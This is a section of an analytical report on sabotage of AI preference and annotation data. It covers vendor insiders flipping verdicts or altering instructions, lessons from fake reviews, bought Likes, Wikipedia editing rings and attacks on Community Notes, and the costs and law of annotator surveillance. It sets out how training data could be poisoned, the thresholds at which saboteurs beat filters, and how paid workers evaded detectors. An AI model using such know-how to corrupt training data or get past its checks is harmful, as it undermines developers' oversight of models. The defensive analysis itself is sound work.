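In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance that treats the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as major risks. It advises organizations that train AI systems to get data from reliable sources, record where the data came from and limit who can access them. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file, and digital signatures, which show who approved a version.

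The agencies recommend recording every change in a signed, append-only ledger to prevent any one party from changing the data unnoticed. This would address the threat of a vendor's employee editing verdicts after review. NIST, the US standards agency, had already advised developers in 2024 to check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using them to train or align a model. Both documents are recommendations that vendors are not legally required to follow.

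If a vendor digitally signs its data only at delivery, the developer can detect changes made in transit but not earlier changes made on the vendor's systems. To detect those, the developer would need a copy of each label from the moment the annotator submits it, or a signature made at that moment with a key the vendor does not control. It could then automatically check every delivered label against the original, and any unexplained difference would show that someone had changed the data.

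Without such a record, the developer might have to relabel thousands of comparisons to notice that someone at the vendor had flipped 5% of the verdicts.

Developers' published security commitments concentrate on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 version, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework define their security levels mainly by how well they prevent outsiders from stealing those weights. These protections do little against false labels that enter through a vendor. Many vendors offer customers a SOC 2 report, an independent audit of a company's controls. The report must cover security, but covering the accuracy of data processing is optional. Even an audit of processing would test whether the system recorded annotators' verdicts correctly, not whether the verdicts were honest.

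Contracts may demand more, but developers rarely publish them, and written requirements may go unenforced. In the Bulba case, according to the former queue manager, customers required workers on some projects to have certain degrees, but nobody verified that they did. A developer could check workers' qualifications itself by interviewing a random sample of them, if the contract allows this and the vendor does not choose the sample.

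A record of submissions would not reveal a change to the instructions, because annotators would follow the changed instructions honestly and their verdicts would reach the developer unaltered. The developer would also have to record the instructions each annotator saw and compare them with the ones it wrote.

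## Precedents: fake reviews, editing rings and sabotaged crowd projects

Like annotation, online shops, social networks, Wikipedia and volunteer projects combine many people's judgments into a result. All of them have caught groups deliberately manipulating these results, and researchers have measured the effects some of these groups had.

### Paid reviews on Amazon

Sellers on Amazon can buy five-star reviews through private Facebook groups. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021, published in *Marketing Science* in 2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio counted about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020. Each had some 16,000 members, though many people probably belonged to several.

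The seller tells the shopper to search Amazon for certain keywords rather than sending a link, which Amazon might trace. The shopper buys the product, waits about ten days and posts a detailed review, often with photos. The seller then refunds the price. About 15% of the products also came with a cash payment, which averaged $6.24. Sellers accepted only US residents who had written reviews before. Because the shoppers had bought the products, their reviews carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label.

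Under the study's formula, a fake review for a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make costs the seller about $19 in manufacturing, commission, tax and payment fees. The seller earns that back with 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes about eight. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for products that cost less to make.

Research assistants followed about 1,500 of these products. After a campaign began, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20.

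Many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so He and colleagues looked for a way to isolate the effect of the reviews. In March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around then gained almost no reviews. The other products ended up with sales ranks about 31% lower than these, where rank 1 is the best seller. The paper gives the reduction as 45.5%, but that is how much higher the ranks of the 74 products were.

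Once sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, as disappointed customers posted ratings that corrected the fake ones. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when the buying began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. People who use a chatbot never see the comparisons used to train it, so they can't correct a false one.

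Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products. The median campaign lasted six days, but the median deletion came 53 days after the review appeared, and the average one came after more than 100 days. The deleted reviews were longer than the surviving ones and had more photos, so anyone who graded them one at a time would probably have rated them highly. During the March purge, deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than products, which suggests that Amazon relied on each account's activity across many products.

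### Accounts that act in step

A single Facebook Like gives almost no clue about whether it is sincere, so *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) searches for groups of accounts. People who sell Likes control a limited number of accounts and have to reuse them for many customers. The program therefore looks for at least $n$ accounts that liked the same $m$ pages, with all the Likes on any one page falling within a short period. It also catches accounts that match on most but not all of the pages.

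Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but the paper gives an example with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week. Without detection, a spammer with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could deliver 100,000 Likes at once. Under these limits, all 1,000 accounts can safely like four pages, and 19 accounts can like each of the other 96, for a total of 5,824 Likes. Each of the 96 pages can then gain only 19 more per week, so the full order would take about a year. A patient attacker could still complete it, but a year's delay would ruin most businesses of this kind.

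Facebook ran the program regularly. In February 2013 its staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the program had flagged, and all 22 were fraudulent. With a sample that small, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%, and the check didn't measure how many fraudulent groups the program missed.

Only five of the 22 groups consisted of fake accounts. In 13, a malicious browser extension had clicked Like from real users' accounts, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Most of the people behind the flagged accounts were therefore victims. Annotators who vote alike might similarly be using the same chatbot or browser tool without having coordinated.

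Matching behavior is also weaker evidence of coordination in annotation. Facebook users choose from millions of pages, so 20 people who pick the same five in a week are very unlikely to have done so by chance. Annotators choose between two answers on tasks that the platform assigns, and two honest people usually agree. A developer would learn more from what annotators control, such as when they log in, which device they use and how they write.

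### Hired crowds that adapt

Attackers can also hire people instead of writing bots. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues examined seven years of job postings, up to 2011, on the freelancing site Freelancer.com. In a random sample of 2,000 jobs, 29% were for some form of online abuse, such as opening accounts in bulk or manipulating search results.

The researchers posted their own jobs, hiring ten workers to find 1,000 followers each for ten pages on a social network. They asked for followers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Some workers finished in two days. Although the researchers had hired the workers separately, some pairs of orders shared as many as half of their followers. Only one worker seems to have delivered real people, and that worker's followers did not overlap with anyone else's.

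This experiment is the best evidence that two annotation vendors may be drawing on the same people. Its ten suppliers provided far fewer than ten independent crowds, and the buyer discovered this only by comparing the deliveries account by account. A developer could make the same comparison only if its vendors disclosed who their annotators are.

Customer ratings did not help Motoyama and colleagues choose a supplier. One worker with an average rating of 9.6 out of 10 filled an order for 5,000 email accounts by pasting the same 508 repeatedly. Buyers of followers may rate bad work highly because they can't easily check it. Buyers of expert demonstrations also have trouble checking what they receive.

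People were paid through two websites to follow accounts or repost messages on the Chinese social network Weibo. The websites published records of every job. In *Man vs. Machine*, Wang, Wang and colleagues used these records to identify 34,505 of the workers' Weibo accounts. Weibo had blocked 5,558 of them, or 16%, although the records covered about three years.

The researchers then trained software to recognize the remaining accounts from 35 features, such as how often other users commented on their posts. The best version was right 95% of the time, and 99% for workers who had completed more than 100 jobs. These workers were 9% of the total and did 90% of the work.

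That accuracy depended on the workers not trying to hide. Wang and colleagues simulated workers who changed some features to match a typical user:

- With full knowledge of the software, changing one well-chosen feature let 20% to 50% of workers escape, and changing five let 99% escape.
- Workers who knew only how typical users behave, and changed the 15 features on which they differed most, escaped up to 98% of the time. The result depended heavily on the type of software.
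- Workers who changed 15 features at random escaped less than 40% of the time.

The detector trained on the busiest workers was the most accurate, but it was also easier to evade. It was trained to recognize extreme behavior, so workers could avoid detection by acting slightly more like normal users. The simulation doesn't account for the paid jobs a worker gives up by behaving like a typical user. Many real workers were already disguising themselves with less loss of paid work, using software that posted harmless messages between the paid ones. An annotator who answers honestly on every topic but one hides in much the same way.

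Secrecy helps the defender here, which supports OpenAI's rule that reviewers must not tell annotators why they are under suspicion. But the rule also prevents honest annotators from defending themselves when they are suspected.

The websites' managers had more power than any worker, because they could significantly reduce the detector's accuracy by adding carefully designed accounts to its training data. A vendor that supplies a developer with examples of "good" and "bad" annotators would be in a similar position.

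### Outsiders and insiders on Wikipedia

In August 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that volunteer editors had blocked 381 accounts on English Wikipedia, part of a network the editors called Orangemoody. Its members wrote to businesses and artists whose draft articles had been rejected, posed as established editors, and offered to publish the articles for a fee. Some victims then had to keep paying to protect their articles from deletion.

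Volunteers linked the accounts through their editing patterns and technical records, and deleted 210 articles. The investigation took several weeks. The records covered only late April to early August, and the investigators suspected that the network had started earlier.

According to an assessment the Wikimedia Foundation published in 2021, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from about 2011 to 2020 and gave many articles a nationalist slant, including those on the fascist Ustasha regime of the Second World War. Wikipedia's administrators can delete pages and block other editors, and this group blocked people who objected.

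In 2013, newspapers reported on the group that controlled Croatian Wikipedia, and Croatia's education minister advised students not to use the site. It kept control for about seven more years because complaints made within the Croatian edition went to the group's own members. The group lost control only after editors from outside that edition intervened.

The network of 381 accounts relied on disguises, and ordinary editors could remove it once they saw the pattern. A much smaller group with the power to block people could act openly. In annotation, a few senior reviewers or vendor managers could do the same by rejecting work they disagree with and dismissing the annotators who produce it. The vendor's agreement rate would rise as the annotators who disagreed left.

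### Sabotage of a shared puzzle

In 2011 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a competition to reconstruct shredded documents. A team at the University of California, San Diego invited the public to help assemble the pieces. According to *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), the team lost its lead after coordinated attacks, repeated overnight, wiped out its progress. Taking a puzzle apart is much easier than solving it, so the attackers could destroy the work with far less effort than it had taken.

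*Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020) also describes sabotage of a team's platform, along with impersonation of the team on social media. But it says the victim was a team led from the Masdar Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and that this team won. That seems to be a mistake, since DARPA announced in December 2011 that a small team from San Francisco had won. Both papers report that saboteurs attacked a crowdsourced team in the contest.

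An annotator cannot do this kind of damage, because a false verdict doesn't erase anyone else's work, but a vendor's employee with permission to edit files can. The puzzle team could see that its progress was gone. Reversing 5% of the verdicts in a file would be harder to notice, because the number of rows would stay the same. Keeping a separate copy of each submission would protect against both deletions and reversals.

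In an earlier DARPA contest, in 2009, teams had to find ten balloons placed around the United States. Most of the reports that the winning team received were false, and some included fabricated photographs of people posing as DARPA officials. The team filtered them and still found all ten balloons, because it was easy to check whether a balloon was at a reported location. Most preference comparisons can't be checked in this way.

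### A rating system built to resist factions

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is designed to withstand partisan voting. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software models the rating that volunteer $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous the volunteer is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the volunteer's leaning $f_u$ by the note's leaning $f_n$. If a volunteer has a leaning of 1 and a note has a leaning of 0.5, this term adds 0.5 to the predicted rating. For a volunteer with a leaning of −1, it subtracts 0.5. Praise from one side therefore shifts $f_n$ more than $i_n$. X publishes a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is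 between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note generally needs support from people who usually disagree. The software also discards ratings from volunteers who match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated data, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 volunteers who gave about 170 ratings each. Some volunteers were saboteurs who, without coordinating, marked every helpful note they rated as unhelpful. Once saboteurs made up about 12% of the pool, the system published none of the truly helpful notes, and every note it did publish was unhelpful.

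The filter removed most of the saboteurs when their share was below roughly 10%. Above 12%, they shifted the decisions that the filter compares people with, so it no longer detected them. Dawid–Skene failed similarly, but only when a majority of hostile accounts outvoted the honest ones.

Saboteurs who attacked only one side's notes began to do damage at about 5% of the pool, but had to make up about 20% to suppress all of that side's helpful notes. The other side's notes were unaffected. In these data, about 38% of notes deserved publication and half of those were targets, so a saboteur lied about only 19% of the notes they rated. The filter tolerates mismatches on a third of ratings, which is probably why it was slow to react. If the honest volunteers were polarized or chose notes by political side, saboteurs making up as little as 5% of the pool could suppress 90% of the targets.

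These results come from simulations in which the saboteurs always know which notes are truly helpful. Even without saboteurs, the system left at least three in ten helpful notes unpublished under realistic patterns of rating. But the simulation spreads saboteurs across all notes at random, while real volunteers choose what to rate. The average note on X has about 71 ratings, so 18 extra accounts could supply 20% of the ratings on one note. Truong and colleagues did not test such a concentrated attack, but visitors to Chatbot Arena could also choose which chatbots to vote on, and a few hundred votes were enough for an attack to work there.

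One strong warning sign was a fall from about 20% to 1% in the share of the targeted side's notes that X's software published. Using that sign requires sorting the notes by side correctly, and the software's own estimates of $f_n$ can be inaccurate. A developer could watch for a similar drop in preference data by tracking, for example, how often answers that criticize a certain company win their comparisons. If the rate dropped after a vendor added new annotators, the developer would know to check those annotators.

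Developers could not easily adopt the Community Notes method because it needs several ratings of the same item from people with different leanings, and most preference comparisons get only one rating.

### What carries over to annotation

People who coordinate leave traces that don't show in any single judgment. Amazon seems to have found fake reviews through the accounts that wrote them, Facebook found bought Likes through groups of accounts, and Wikipedia's volunteers found the Orangemoody editing ring through links between accounts. A developer needs records that show such links, and which records do so varies from case to case.

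| Case | Time before correction | Comparable sign in annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Median of 53 days | Suspicious work by the same person on several projects |
| Orangemoody | More than three months | Shared devices, addresses or writing style |
| Croatian Wikipedia | About nine years | Repeated complaints about the same reviewers |
| Shredded documents | Damage visible at once | Delivered files that differ from the original submissions |
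| Community Notes (simulated) | Not measured | One side of a topic suddenly losing its comparisons |

Correction often comes too late to prevent the harm. Amazon took a median of 53 days to delete fake reviews. If a developer took that long to act on false labels, a six-week annotation contract would already be over, and the developer might have trained a model on the data. It could still drop the false labels and train again if it had recorded which annotator supplied each one, but that is more work than deleting reviews from a web page.

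Outsiders could study nearly all of these cases because the evidence was public. Research assistants read the sellers' Facebook posts, employers posted the Weibo workers' jobs publicly, Wikipedia keeps the history of every page, and X publishes its code and ratings. Annotation data are private, so a vendor and its customer may be the only ones able to notice manipulation, and both have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

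Privacy also makes it harder for the attacker to learn what works. A seller on Amazon can watch a product's rating rise, and a Weibo worker can see which accounts get blocked and adjust. An annotator usually doesn't know whether the developer kept the data or whether the model changed. An attack that works well on a public website may therefore fail in annotation because the attacker can't tell how to improve it.

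Employers also know who their annotators are. In 2011 a buyer could get 1,000 Facebook friends for $26, while each new annotator account requires passing an identity check or an interview, or renting someone else's name.

Pay gives most annotators something to lose, but it also removes a cost that limits review fraud. A seller on Amazon has to recover about $19 for every fake review, while someone who joins an annotation project to change the model earns wages for doing it. A sponsor who bribes existing annotators would still have to pay them enough to risk their jobs.

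The insider problem applies most directly to annotation, and private data make it worse. Croatian readers could see the slanted articles and complain to newspapers. But annotators whose reviewers keep overruling them on one topic have usually signed confidentiality agreements, and their complaints go to the vendor that employs those reviewers. A developer could let annotators report such a pattern to its own staff, and could ask people outside the vendor to recheck samples of both rejected and accepted work.

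## What monitoring annotators costs them, and what it buys

Amazon, Facebook and volunteers at Wikipedia caught manipulators by finding links between their accounts. An annotation vendor can do the same only if it collects data about the people behind its accounts. Some vendors collect a lot, including screenshots and videos of annotators' faces. These records help against some kinds of bad annotator but do little against others.

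### What each method can catch

Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform, is the best-documented example of annotator monitoring. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to ask for a person's location and government ID, such as a driver's license. Scale also uses the firm Persona to verify its users' identities and skills. Outlier's own policy also covers selfies, facial measurements, device identifiers and activity records, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

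| Method | Who it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ID document at sign-up | Someone using an invented name | An owner who passes the check and hands over the account |
| Repeated face video | An impostor on a rented account | An owner who shows up for every check |
| Location and internet address | An impostor in another country | An impostor in the right country |
| Device identifiers | One person running several sybil accounts on one computer | Accounts on separate devices |
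| Time tracking | A spammer who claims hours without working | Careless work at a normal pace |
| Screenshots and screen video | A spammer with a chatbot open on the same screen | A chatbot on a phone |
| Keystroke and mouse records | Software that answers by itself, or pasted text | A person who retypes a chatbot's answer |

A saboteur who works under their own name passes every identity check in the table, because the ID is genuine, the face matches and the country is right. A screenshot would show them reading two answers and choosing one, as it would for an honest annotator who prefers the same answer. Monitoring would catch the saboteur only by accident, for example if they left a message from a sponsor open on the screen.

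Identity checks still help against saboteurs indirectly, because they restore the safeguards that rented accounts weaken, such as caps on each person's work. A saboteur whose real name is on file also has more to lose. These benefits come from knowing who is working, so they don't require recording keystrokes.

An ID check may not cover everyone who can access an account. Under Outlier's *Privacy Policy*, if a business partner set up a contributor's account, the partner's administrator may be able to control the account and access the information in it.

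### Pictures of the screen

Outlier published terms for its screen-monitoring tool on August 19, 2026. According to Popular AI, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute on certain projects and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other browser tabs, notifications and information about third parties. Scale's terms rule out webcam and microphone recording, and the tool captures keystrokes only if they appear on the screen.

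The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that a Scale spokesperson told Reuters contributors activate the tool themselves. Those who refuse can't do paid sessions on projects that require it, but they keep their accounts and can work on other projects.

Scale deletes ordinary pictures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. Seven days is long enough to catch a spammer who has a chatbot open, but often too short to investigate sabotage. A developer that receives data once a week would get the first day's labels just before that day's pictures were deleted, and finding the false labels could then take thousands of comparisons. Keeping the pictures longer would help investigators but give a thief more to steal. Workers suing Mercor allege that its breach exposed screenshots of their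 computers.

### The complaints against Scale AI

The Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on October 27, 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It represents one Outlier worker in each complaint (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies based in the EU usually answer to a single lead regulator. Scale has no main establishment there, so each worker complained in their own country.

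One grievance concerns trackers, small programs that report what a visitor does on a website. The complaints describe up to 19 of them on Outlier, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026). DiPLab, a Paris-based research group, found that someone could use these records to reconstruct a work session as a video. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* lists trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook, the survey company Sprig and the data-analysis company Datadog. According to noyb, the trackers also followed what people did outside Outlier.

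Trackers that record mouse movements could help a platform recognize bots, but advertising trackers have no obvious use against impostors, spammers or saboteurs. Outlier's policy describes sharing personal information with advertising networks for marketing. However, volny.centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) points out that sending data to these companies does not prove that anyone used the data to target advertisements.

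Scale monitors annotators partly to protect clients' confidential projects, but the trackers might undermine that protection. If the page details the trackers send identify a project, Facebook's owner, Meta, could learn something about Scale's work for Google or OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Meta has done this.

The complainants also object to Persona's face checks, which require workers to film their faces and upload identity documents. Workers reported having to repeat the checks without explanation. Persona may also collect location and credit data, according to Clubic, and noyb considers the whole procedure disproportionate. But face checks have to be repeated to be useful against rented accounts. The harder questions for regulators are how many repetitions the risk justifies and whether a platform has to tell workers what prompted each one.

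The remaining claim is that four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no reply. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests. Even a request sent on the last day of May would have been almost five months old when noyb filed. This may be the easiest claim to settle, because it depends on whether Scale answered the requests.

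Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it tells contributors about its practices and requires their consent, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it does not sell workers' personal data or use that data to train customers' models. No regulator had established wrongdoing by November 3, according to Popular AI.

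### The research behind the complaints

The complaints grew out of research that was intended from the start for use in legal action. In *AI Workers’ rights litigation*, Le Bonniec and Casilli describe a project on an unnamed platform that hires "AI trainers" in the EU. They planned 30 interviews across 12 countries and collected more than 50 internal training documents. Engineers from the group Reversing.Works then examined what data the platform collected, and lawyers from the French association Intérêt à Agir helped plan the complaints.

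This design is suited to finding violations, but it can't show how common they are. The project's summary also doesn't mention any attempt to measure how much fraud the monitoring prevents. The technical findings are easier to check than the interviews, because a regulator can inspect the same trackers.

Thomas Le Bonniec studied Outlier for two years, and workers told him that it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes per task. A bonus like that encourages the careless work that monitoring is supposed to catch. It also makes honest people look like spammers, since reviewers on some projects treat fast work as suspicious.

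### What annotators say about monitoring and bans

Mark Graham, who directs the Fairwork project at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Context that everything in this work is monitored (*EU law 'last best hope' to protect ghost workers feeding AI*). He said companies assess workers on speed and quality, and in many places people who miss their targets come in at night or on weekends without pay. Monitoring in such workplaces mostly serves to raise output, and speed targets may lower the quality of the data.

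Workers also complain about what happens after an accusation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, describes a worker who lost access to their account for allegedly breaking the rules and received neither pay nor a proper reply. People on Mechanical Turk have complained of suspensions they could not appeal. Such complaints don't show how many suspensions were mistakes, since workers who had cheated might make them too.

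Better evidence of wrongful bans comes from Scale itself. In 2025, Business Insider found Scale files that anyone could open, and one of them listed contractors the company had "mistakenly banned". The list can include only the errors that someone noticed. Other files named people suspected of cheating, so an innocent person may have had the accusation made public along with their email address.

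### How many of the accused are innocent

When cheating is rare, even an accurate test can flag more honest people than cheaters. Zhang and colleagues' test for AI agents, described earlier, wrongly flagged 2.4% of people who took it in person. If a vendor gave it to 10,000 annotators, 100 of whom used agents, and it caught all 100, it would also flag about 238 of the 9,900 honest people. About 70% of those flagged would then be honest. If 3,800 of the 10,000 used agents, which is close to the corrected estimate for Mechanical Turk, and the test again caught them all, only about 4% of those flagged would be honest.

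A second test with the same false-alarm rate would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's, because only about six honest people would fail both. In practice, an honest person who fails one test because they work in an unusual way may well fail the other for the same reason.

Continuous monitoring creates many chances for a mistake. Under Outlier's terms, software can trigger a suspension or withhold payment, in severe cases on the basis of a single picture. Someone who works 20 hours a week for 50 weeks produces about 60,000 pictures. If the software wrongly flagged one picture in a million as a severe violation, that person would have about a 6% chance of being falsely accused during the year, and about 580 people in a pool of 10,000 would be. If a human reviewed each case and cleared 90% of them, about 60 people would still be wrongly accused. Scale has not published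 its error rate.

Mistaken bans also affect the data. Annotators are more likely to be banned if the software flags their habits as unusual, for example because they travel, share a computer with a relative or read very fast. If those people also tend to judge answers differently, the remaining annotators will represent the public less well.

### What monitoring costs the developer

In experiments with gig workers, Liang and colleagues found that people want extra pay before they accept a monitored job. A developer would have to weigh that premium against other uses of the money, such as extra review, which would help expose an annotator who quietly flips a few labels. Monitoring would reveal nothing about such an annotator.

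Platforms may not pay extra for monitoring workers who have few other options. Those annotators then lose privacy without compensation, while those with better offers leave. These departures could matter most among specialists such as doctors and lawyers, whose work is also the hardest to check.

There is little evidence that monitoring improves annotation quality. The strongest comes from the 2018 wave of fraud on Mechanical Turk, where screening by IP address kept out many careless respondents and drew few complaints. That was a light check aimed at a large, visible problem, so it doesn't support recording keystrokes in a pool where most annotators are honest.

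### What European law allows

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for collecting personal data. Consent is one ground, but it must be freely given, which is doubtful when refusing means losing paid work. Scale's public reply emphasized consent, but according to its August notice, Scale relies instead on "legitimate interests" for screen monitoring. This ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Scale treats the click that starts screen sharing as technical permission only.

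The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has explained how that test applies to video cameras. An organization must consider what people reasonably expect and take measures to limit the effect on them (EDPB, 2026). If regulators apply the same reasoning to screens, Scale's seven-day deletion and its restriction to active sessions would count in its favor, but pictures of private messages would count against it.

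Face checks are subject to a stricter rule because the GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. That rule may change. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU agreed on October 21 to support new exceptions for certain biometric identity checks, with safeguards. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts its position. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a commentary on the wider reform, objects to loosening the rules when workers already have no meaningful control over where their data go.

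The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, adds rules for people who find work through apps and websites. Its rules on monitoring cover self-employed people as well as employees, and work done online as well as in person. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* describes how representatives of online data workers campaigned for the directive at the European Parliament in February 2024.

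The directive restricts some of the methods in the table above. Platforms may not use automated systems to process private conversations or collect data while a person is not working or offering to work. They may catch impostors by comparing a worker's face with an image the worker gave them earlier, but they may not identify a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. Such a search could have caught one person using several accounts under different names, so platforms will have to look for these sybil accounts in other ways, such as through payment details.

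A human must also make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review and should get an answer within two weeks. OpenAI's rule that reviewers must not tell annotators what raised suspicion could conflict with these requirements if a platform covered by the directive suspended someone over that suspicion. The platform could keep some secrecy by disclosing the evidence about the person's own work, such as a list of disputed labels, but not the threshold that triggered the investigation.

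National authorities have acted against platforms before. Le Bonniec cited Italy's 2021 fine against the delivery company Glovo over similar game-like incentives. Legislatures outside Europe often look to these laws when they draft their own, according to *Data Laws at Work* (2025), but a vendor could respond to strict rules by moving work to countries without them.

### Checking the work or the worker

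Platforms have good reason to monitor annotators as well as their data. Work done by chatbots or by people on rented accounts can be good enough to pass both reviewers and gold questions. Only information about the worker or the device can reliably reveal these substitutions.

Checks on the data work better against sabotage than monitoring annotators does, because a saboteur has to submit false labels. They also apply equally to everyone. Getting a second opinion on a comparison doesn't require screenshots, and a mistaken flag leads to a review of the work before anyone loses income. But exposing a careful saboteur this way can take thousands of labels, so the platform has to know that the same person submitted all of them.

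A vendor could therefore check identity at sign-up, repeat the check occasionally or when the device changes, and record screens only for accounts whose work already looks questionable. Most honest annotators would then never have their screens recorded. The vendor would catch fewer people who paste from chatbots, so it might still want wider recording on projects where a developer needs answers written entirely by humans.

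Monitoring annotators does not protect against the vendor itself. The vendor holds the recordings and decides whom to suspend, so a corrupt manager could use the recordings to remove annotators who object to a slanted instruction. Monitoring would also miss a vendor employee who edits verdicts after annotators submit them, unless the vendor records its own staff too and lets the developer see those records.
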